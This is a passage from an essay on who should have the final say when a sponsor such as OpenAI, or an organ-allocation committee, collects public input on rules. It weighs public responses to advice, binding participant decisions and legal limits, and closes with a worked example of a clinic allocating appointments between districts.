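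Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and deferred a change on erotica, although participants had supported both. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

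### Who has the last word?

OpenAI had a reason for overruling its participants on political content. The participants had judged single answers, and one persuasive message may be harmless even if millions of them would do harm. A sponsor often knows about a risk that nobody in the discussion had reason to consider. But the company also decides whether its own reason is good enough, and it has commercial interests in that decision.

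One modest remedy is to make the sponsor respond publicly to the advice it receives. In June 2013 the kidney committee showed the network's board the comments it had received along with its responses, and OPTN/UNOS (2013) records that in some cases the committee made no changes. People whose advice the committee had rejected could at least see that and ask why. A better remedy would be for the sponsor to take its reason for disagreeing back to the participants before deciding. Some of OpenAI's participants might have changed their minds about political messages after considering their use on a large scale.

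Making the participants' decision binding would stop a sponsor from ignoring it, but participants can be unjust too. Robinson mentions surveys in which members of the public wanted to give former alcoholics lower priority for liver transplants, even when those patients were likely to do better than others. A few days of discussion might soften that view, but nobody should have to rely on it. The usual reply is that the law should rule out some choices in advance, as the Age Discrimination Act did. Legal limits can be clumsy, as that case also shows, but courts can protect former alcoholics better than a sympathetic majority can.

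The clinic could combine the two. The council could require at least 40 appointments for each district and promise to adopt whatever division a jury of residents chooses within that limit. The jury could then give South anything from 40 to 60 appointments. The clinic would prevent 9.2 admissions a round if South got 40 and 8.8 if it got 60, so the jury's choice would change the total by at most 0.4. Neither a majority from North nor a manager who disliked the jury's decision could leave South with nothing.
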